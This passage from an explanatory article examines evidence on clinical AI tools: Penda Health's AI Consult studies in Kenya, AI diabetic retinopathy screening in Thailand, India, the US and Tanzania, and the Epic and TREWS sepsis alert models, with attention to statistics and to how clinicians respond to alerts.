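Patients didn't clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' behavior is also a doubtful guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

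OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The random assignment and blind ratings limit how far those interests could have affected the result, but a replication by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

### "Left in red"

To see whether clinicians were acting on the most serious alerts, Penda tracked its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the LLM's last response was red in at least one category. A visit stays red if the clinician acknowledges the alert and carries on, but if she fixes the problem, the LLM checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green.

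This number is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Penda also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians who didn't have access to it. The LLM made the same checks and logged the results but didn't show them to the clinicians. Penda could therefore measure how often visits ended in red without visible alerts.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the pop-ups were making almost no difference. Penda's reviewers thought most of the red alerts were good, so they concluded that clinicians were either not seeing or not heeding them. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored them because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

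In March Penda began what it calls active deployment. At each clinic, respected colleagues called "peer champions" showed others how they used the tool and coached them weekly. Training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda told each clinician in the AI group their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. It also publicly recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

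The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the rate in shadow mode stayed at about 40%. The steady shadow rate rules out some other explanations, such as a change in the kinds of patients who came in. But Penda had also spent February making the software respond faster, adjusting the prompts and making red alerts appear more reliably. Korom and colleagues credit both these fixes and the coaching, and the study can't separate their effects.

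The change in clinical errors is less clear than the change in alerts:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Three of the four improved, and the choice of tests got slightly worse. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the change between periods was borderline for history-taking and treatment and could easily be chance for diagnosis. Active deployment probably helped, but the table is weaker evidence of this than the drop from 40% to 20% suggests.

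The left-in-red rate is also a flawed target because it counts every visit that ends in red against the clinician, even if she was right to reject the alert. When the LLM's last check of a diagnosis was red, physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of cases. Yet by the end of the study, the best-performing tenth of clinicians had brought their rate down to zero. They may have added details that resolved the alerts, but they may also have followed some alerts they should have dismissed, since ranking clinicians by this rate encourages them to do so. Penda could check by having a physician review samples of the alerts that clinicians dismissed and those they followed.

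At the other end, the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved and then slipped back. Coaching doesn't work on everyone.

One encouraging sign suggested that clinicians were learning to avoid some problems before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the LLM's first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but held steady in the other group. The study didn't test whether clinicians would keep avoiding these problems without the tool, or would lose skills by depending on it.

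Shadow mode also recorded what clinicians without the tool had missed. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in the comparison group. The LLM had logged several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the LLM had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when the pop-ups didn't appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths might have been preventable.

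### The trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to test whether patients benefited began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyze the trial.

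The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or had suffered from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

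Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The crude odds ratio (odds are failures divided by non-failures) is about 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. But the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool.

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. In Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. Some clinics probably see sicker patients than others, and a group with more patients from those clinics would have more failures even if the tool had no effect. The adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic and the clinical officer, so it comes closer to comparing patients at the same clinic.

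An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 130 of 5,000 (2.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because a larger share of the patients seen with it came from the clinic with sicker patients.

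The adjusted figure, 0.77, is an estimate of what would have happened if the groups had been comparable. It is the better figure to use, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures, and its interval runs from a large benefit to a small harm. Treatment failed in eight more patients with the tool than without it, but a reader could easily conclude the opposite from NPR's description of a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

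The estimated effect also favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. These estimates aren't independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each one toward the average for all the clinics.

The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a coauthor, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his coauthor Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. In the earlier chain from patients at risk to patients helped, this means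 that few patients were at risk.

The notes improved with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high. This is weaker evidence of better care than it seems, because clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes. When the researchers checked specific practices, they found no clear improvement in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed real changes.

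The LLM in AI Consult cost four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and supporting the system. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the LLM's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. They rated the rest neutral.

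Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Clinicians rejected the LLM's advice completely in only 232 cases, so complete rejection can't explain most of the 716 decisions that the panel found unjustified. At least 484 of those decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Most of these clinicians must have followed only part of it. For example, a clinician might correct a dose but not order the test that the LLM also recommended.

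The trial doesn't establish why clinicians stopped halfway. They had the authority to act, and the alert reached them during the visit, but they may have been short of time. Some patients may have refused a test because of the cost, since about 44% of the visits in the 2025 study were cash visits. The panel read the records afterward, with no patients waiting, and might not have known about problems like these. Njeri estimates that the recommendations help about half the time and are seldom wrong when they don't.

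Penda's clinicians caught 42% of the bad advice from the first version, so they were not a strong barrier against it. For red alerts in the second version, clinicians only half followed good advice much more often than the tool gave unsafe advice. A hospital that judged its human reviewers only by how many AI errors they caught would miss the half-followed advice. The clinicians are also nearly the only external check on the tool, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

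### How much credit the coaching deserves

The background version of AI Consult reduced errors in a study with active deployment. It didn't reduce treatment failures in a trial where nobody added incentives or enforcement to promote its use. Coaching may explain the difference, but the two results are also for different outcomes.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
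| Support for uptake | Coaching, individual feedback and recognition from March | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Quality of notes | Better with the tool | Better with the tool |
| Median visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

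The story depends on comparing different outcomes from the two studies. Where they measured similar things, their results mostly agree. In both, physicians preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and neither found a clear benefit for patients. If the trial's main outcome had been errors in notes, people would probably say the tool had succeeded without coaching.

The trial also didn't fully separate the tool's effect from that of coaching. It began days after the first study ended, in the same network and with about the same number of clinicians, so many of them had probably just spent seven weeks hearing about their left-in-red rates. Some clinicians without the tool may have used it in the first study and kept the habits they learned, which would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. Penda also has regular audits, peer review and feedback for all its staff,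 so "no added incentives" means something different there than in a clinic without these.

Clinicians in the trial may have engaged with the tool less than those in the first study. In the first study, clinicians spent over three minutes longer with patients when they had the tool, while in the trial the median visit times were the same with and without it. But the studies may have measured time differently. The trial report doesn't give the left-in-red rate, the most useful number for this question. The 19.5% of alerts that clinicians followed fully isn't a substitute, because following part of the advice can be enough to turn a red alert yellow.

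The best evidence for active deployment therefore comes from the first study, where the left-in-red rate halved in one group and didn't change in the other. This comparison shows that clinicians can ignore an accurate, well-timed alert even when they are required to acknowledge it, and that an organization can change this within weeks. But it doesn't show how much of the change came from coaching rather than better software, or whether patients' health improved.

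Penda could test the effect of the coaching fairly cheaply by giving every clinician the same version of AI Consult and randomly choosing which clinics get peer champions and individual feedback. Physicians would then review both the alerts that clinicians followed and the ones they dismissed, so that following a bad alert would also count as a failure.

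## Diabetic eye screening with and without a human reader

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels in the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment often prevents it if doctors find the disease early. Early detection requires regular eye exams, which many patients don't get. In the United States, fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

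In a screening program, somebody photographs the retina, a reader grades the photographs, the clinic refers patients who may need treatment, and an eye specialist examines and treats them. AI systems check whether the photographs are usable and grade them, while people still do everything else.

| Step | Thai clinics before AI | Thai clinics with Google's system | American clinics with IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
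| Photograph the retina | Nurse | Nurse | Clinic staff |
| Check and grade the photographs | Nurse, then a remote specialist | AI, then a remote specialist | AI |
| Refer the patient | Clinic, on the specialist's advice | Clinic, on the AI's advice | Clinic, on the AI's result |
| Examine and treat | Eye specialist | Eye specialist | Eye specialist |

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the country's roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and gave a first opinion. They could often tell that something was wrong but not how serious it was. One nurse said in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and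 colleagues, 2020), "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

Nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results came back one or two weeks later. MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system could in principle return a result in under 10 minutes.

Beede, a researcher at Google, describes the fieldwork in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, her team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

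The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Rejecting poor images was cautious, because a blur or dark patch might hide signs of disease in the retina.

That caution meant extra travel for patients, because the original protocol required anyone with an ungradable image to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. If one patient in five gets no result, a clinic that screens 50 people sends 10 of them on that trip. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The researchers eventually changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records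 before deciding whether to refer the patient.

Slow internet also delayed the clinics, because the system had to upload each image before grading it. A nurse at one clinic, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., said staff screened only 10 people in the first two hours. Some patients had to come back another day, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

The distance to a hospital affected who took part. NZ Optics reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could require time, money and a long journey. The AI had shortened the wait for a result but not the journey to the hospital. If nurses mainly discouraged people who lived far from a hospital, the study lost the patients who would have found a referral hardest to act on.

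Nurses did see advantages in the AI. Some hoped to improve their own reading by comparing it with the AI's, and others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said patients cared less about whether a human or an AI read their images than about what the visit would be like.

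### The specialists who checked every image

The fieldwork ran alongside a larger study of the system's performance. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI graded images and made referral recommendations in real time. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety check. The researchers compared both sets of readings with grades that a separate panel of retina specialists had agreed on.

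The AI detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening retinopathy, while the specialists who were checking its results detected 84.8%. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the AI and 95.5% for the specialists.

A specialist who is less sensitive than the AI can still make screening safer, depending on what the clinic does when they disagree. If the clinic refers every patient whom either of them flags, sensitivity is at least 91.4%, and higher if the specialist notices cases that the AI missed. False alarms could also rise, from under 5% to about 9% of patients without vision-threatening disease. But if the specialist's reading replaces the AI's, the check makes screening worse, because sensitivity falls to 84.8%.

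The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of retinopathy, swelling in the center of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand reached its 60% target and referred patients at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or 4,250 for each retina specialist. Other ophthalmologists could see many of them, but faster grading doesn't increase the number of eye doctors.

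*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, considers the study's information about care delivery more valuable than its accuracy figures. The commentary says the study left some questions open, including whether patients are more likely to act on a referral if they get it on the spot. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom this kind of screening works worst.

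### From a study to a national program

In 2024 Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that three companies would license the system in India and Thailand. They aim to provide 6 million screenings over 10 years at no cost to patients. According to Google's Thai announcement, about 1 million of these would be in Thailand, through a company called Perceptra.

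The best figures from routine use come from India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023. Ophthalmologists couldn't grade the photographs of 596 of the 4,537 patients, or 13%. Among the rest, the algorithm correctly identified 97% of the patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages. It graded the other 3% as having moderate disease, which still led to a referral.

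About half of the patients it placed in the severe group didn't belong there, even though its specificity was 96%. This happened because only 3.7% of patients had disease that advanced, the same problem of rarity as with the invented prescription warnings.

The Thai program's progress is harder to judge. Google's worldwide total in 2024 was just over 600,000 screenings, about the number Brant and colleagues give for India alone, so Thai clinics had probably contributed a small part of it. Perceptra (2026), announcing its expansion abroad in August, reports that more than 630 Thai hospitals use its chest X-ray software, which is a different product. In November 2026 Sanook, a Thai news site, carried a press item about a plan by the health ministry and the drug company Bayer to screen 4 million people for retinal disease with AI. The targets in these plans are numbers of screenings, so a program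 could meet its target without treating any more patients.

### What an American clinic still does

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine. The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

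"Autonomous" describes the reading, since the clinic's staff still have plenty to do. In the trial that led to the authorization, they followed these steps:

1. The operator took two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. The software checked the four photographs within seconds. If it rejected them, it indicated whether the problem was the image quality or the area that the photographs covered.
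3. After three failed attempts, the operator put drops in the patient's eyes to widen the pupils, waited up to 30 minutes and tried up to three more times.
4. Once the photographs passed, a second algorithm reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy.

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider images of each patient's eyes and scanned the retina's thickness, and experienced readers graded the images and scans.

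The AI detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The AI flagged all 16 patients with proliferative disease.

IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff led the company. An outside contractor held the results so that IDx couldn't change them. The trial measured whether the AI's readings were right, but it couldn't measure whether they helped anyone, because clinic staff didn't see them.

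The system eventually produced a result for 96.1% of patients, but 23.6% of those patients needed the drops first. Without the drops, about a quarter of all patients would have left with no result, which is roughly the share of images rejected in the Thai clinics. Much of the improvement over Thailand therefore came from a procedure that can take half an hour and needs somewhere for the patient to wait.

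Of the 33 patients who never got a usable image, 10 had more than mild retinopathy. The Thai nurses may often have been right that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, but a clinic can't treat one as a normal result.

The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study that tested IDx-DR 2.0 against specialists' grades. The system's sensitivity for retinopathy that needs a referral was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. A clinic should check which scale its local eye specialists use before relying on either number.

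A human reader might also notice diseases that the software isn't designed to detect. The American trial included 11 patients with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI referred only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the other six had glaucoma. That is about two people in 819, but the clinic would have told them that their screening had found nothing.

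### Liability and payment

A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't check the AI's result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the system's maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability by contract instead of leaving it with the clinician. The review calls this arrangement exceptional. The company says more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The contract presumably covers wrong readings, so it would do little for a patient who gets a correct result but never sees a specialist.

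Since 2021, American clinics have been able to bill for retinal imaging with autonomous analysis under CPT code 92229, and Medicare set a national rate for it in 2022. Completed eye exams also count toward HEDIS and MIPS, two sets of quality measures, as Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Both arrangements reward a clinic for completing the exam, whether or not the patient then gets treatment.

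### The trial in young people

Wolf and colleagues tested whether removing the human reader would get more people examined. They randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to two groups. One had the AI exam during a diabetes clinic visit. The other received a referral to an eye care provider and scripted advice about why the exam mattered.

All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months. The AI group's result isn't surprising, since these patients were already in the building. The trial measures how many people miss an exam when it requires a second appointment. Even with the extra advice, nearly four in five people in the referral group didn't complete one in that time.

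Within six months, 16 of 81 people (20%) in the AI group and 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group saw an eye care provider. The paper compares the 22% with a figure of 64% for the AI group, but the 64% counts only the 25 people the AI flagged, 16 of whom saw a provider. Those 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, so their follow-up rate isn't comparable with the rate for the whole referral group.

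The AI changed who made the visits without increasing their number. None of the 18 people who went in the referral group had eye disease, whereas all 16 who went in the AI group had an abnormal result.

Many of those results were probably false alarms. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI's images estimated its sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. If that review covered all 81 people, the figures imply that 10 had disease and 15 of the 25 referrals were unnecessary. That may be acceptable if it means finding all 10, but families still have to make the trip for each unnecessary referral.

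The trial used the system outside its authorization, which excludes people aged 21 and under. Digital Diagnostics was also among the authors' affiliations.

### Whether a quick result brings patients to a specialist

Other studies have tested whether patients are more likely to see a specialist if they get a result during the visit. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports the largest recent one, a randomized trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a systematic review of six studies, includes a randomized trial in Rwanda and an American program that used IDx-DR to assist human graders.

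| Study | Attended after an AI result during the visit | Attended in the comparison group | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 35.9% | 18.2% | The AI group also had immediate counseling |
| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | The AI changed both who read the images and when the result came |
| United States, adults | 35.5% | 12% | Researchers didn't assign patients at random |
| United States, young people | 64% | 22% | Only the AI group's figure is limited to people with an abnormal result |

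All four favor the quick result, so the effect is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it is due to AI. In Tanzania, someone counseled patients immediately after the screening, which ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes as part of the AI pathway. If a clinic could find a human grader who replied within 10 minutes, that might work just as well.

Among patients in Tanzania who saw a specialist, those screened with AI also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days compared with 36.9 in the standard group. The main result counted only visits within eight weeks. Some patients in the standard group may have gone later, so a longer study might find a smaller gap. An earlier visit is still a benefit because the disease can threaten sight.

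Even with AI and counseling, almost two thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist hadn't seen one after eight weeks.

### What the reader adds

In both countries, a specialist examines the patients whom the AI flags, so a false alarm means an extra trip but shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. The Thai study also had a specialist look at the images of patients whom the AI cleared. With IDx-DR, no specialist does this, so a patient whose disease the AI misses goes home reassured and may not be checked again until the next annual screening.

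The specialist's readings also show whether the software is still working. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* argues that autonomous eye screening improves speed and access but loses this continual feedback. The Indian program recovered some of it by having ophthalmologists grade a 1% sample of images. A program could start with full review and reduce it in stages as the evidence allows.

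In Spain, general practitioners read retinal photographs with help from an AI tool called NaIA-RD. In a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, described in the 2025 review, the tool raised their sensitivity while their specificity stayed high. Used autonomously, it would have cut clinicians' workload by more than three-quarters without missing any sight-threatening cases.

A more accurate reader, human or AI, has limited benefit if patients don't reach treatment. If we combine the Indian figures for image quality and accuracy with the Tanzanian figure for attendance, then of 100 people with sight-threatening retinopathy, about 87 would have usable photographs, the AI would flag 83 of them, and 30 would see a specialist within eight weeks. No single program has these numbers, and real clinics would also refer some people with ungradable images.

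| Change | People who see a specialist |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| The AI misses nobody | 31 |
| Every photograph is usable | 34 |
| Twice as many flagged patients attend | 60 |

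## Sepsis alerts: three ways of placing a person between prediction and treatment

A patient with diabetic retinopathy can usually wait a few weeks for a specialist, but a patient with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, may need treatment within hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States, and mortality that is 4% higher for each hour treatment is delayed. If that is a relative increase, and 15 of every 100 patients would die even with prompt treatment, an hour's delay would add about 6 deaths per 1,000 patients. Staff on a single ward would not notice the difference, but it adds up over thousands of patients.

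American hospitals have to report how often they complete a set of sepsis treatment steps called SEP-1. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps. Staff measure blood lactate, take blood cultures and then give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or high lactate also get a large volume of intravenous fluid. Each step has a time limit, and the average hospital completes the whole set for about 49% of patients. It is often unclear when the time limits should start. In a study at three hospitals, SEP-1 chart reviewers agreed on the start time in only 36% of cases.

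Treatment can also harm a patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis flag. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys couldn't clear the fluid and it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. Hart knew enough to challenge the alert, but the treatment changed only because a physician happened to overhear the argument and ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

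### From a score to an alert

An early-warning model calculates a risk score from data the hospital already collects, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. The software updates the score as new data come in. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

Hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases with the same commercial model was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

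### The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts to busy clinicians

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model's alerts go to clinicians who are already busy with patients.

An earlier team led by Wong published an external validation, a test by people outside the company, in 2021. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and that 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value).

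The number of alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose that 7% of patients have it, about the rate that Wong's team later measured at a hospital in Oregon. Then for every 1,000 patients:

- 70 have sepsis, of whom the model flags 23 and misses 47;
- those 23 make up 12% of all alerts, so there are 23 ÷ 0.12, or about 192 alerts;
- the other 169 alerts are false.

A clinician would have to look into about seven false alarms for each real case, and would still have to find two thirds of the real cases without help.

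Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns nothing new when the score rises because of her order.

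Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, and seem to have stopped paying attention to them. The article attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025 in four health systems. The table converts their results into patients per 1,000, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

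| Per 1,000 patients | Have sepsis | Flagged correctly | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 2021 figures (assuming 7% have sepsis) | 70 | 23 | 47 | 169 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Version 2, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 |
| Version 2, Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others because it used a different threshold. The researchers therefore also ran version 1 silently on the same patients and set it to catch 60% of cases too. Its positive predictive value was then 7–14%, compared with 13–26% for version 2, so version 2 produced roughly half as many false alarms for each case it caught.

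The table makes version 2 look better than it is, partly because it leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, without a blood count. It excludes them because Epic advises against using the score that early. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis patients. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

The table also counts each patient once, while the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted individual scores instead, they found that staff would have had to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

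Another problem is the study's definition of sepsis, which required that clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. It therefore excluded patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case may also count as a correct prediction. The study found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

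By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1. The 2026 study didn't measure whether patients did better. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found its model improved outcomes.

### TREWS: a clinician records a verdict

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It also alerts the clinicians treating the patient, but it prompts them to open a page in the electronic record and enter whether the patient has sepsis.

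*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours. With most systems, they respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. There were 67 alerts per 1,000 visits. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 23, did not confirm it in 37 and never evaluated the other 7.

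The researchers later worked out which patients had really had sepsis, so we can check the clinicians' verdicts. The published counts imply that clinicians screened out about three-quarters of the false alarms they evaluated. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did have sepsis. Some of the patients in the other 29% may have received treatment later anyway, and in other cases the doctor at the bedside may have been right and the researchers' definition wrong. Still, a human check on sepsis alerts clearly misses some real cases as well as screening out false alarms.

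Henry's team interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals about why they used the system. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. Their limited understanding didn't bother them, and they trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were.

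They also wanted to be able to check an alert by looking at the patient. After feedback from clinicians, the developers changed TREWS to send an alert only once there was a sign of organ trouble. The change sacrificed some of the early warning that a predictive model is supposed to provide. It was probably a good trade, since a doctor who sees nothing wrong with the patient may dismiss an early alert and trust the next one less.

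Before TREWS, the hospital used a simpler alert that followed fixed rules. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting him to reorder a lactate test, even for patients he had already said didn't have sepsis. Some of the enthusiasm for TREWS may be relief that the old alert was gone.

### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

The best-known result about TREWS comes from Roy Adams and colleagues' study of mortality at the five hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that they monitored 590,736 patients and analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality in the hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points and a relative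 reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14% of patients died after prompt confirmation and nearly 18% died without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for every 30 patients.

But the researchers didn't choose at random which alerts clinicians would confirm quickly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways:

- A patient with a high fever and an obvious infection is easy to confirm. A patient with unusual symptoms takes longer to diagnose and may be harder to treat.
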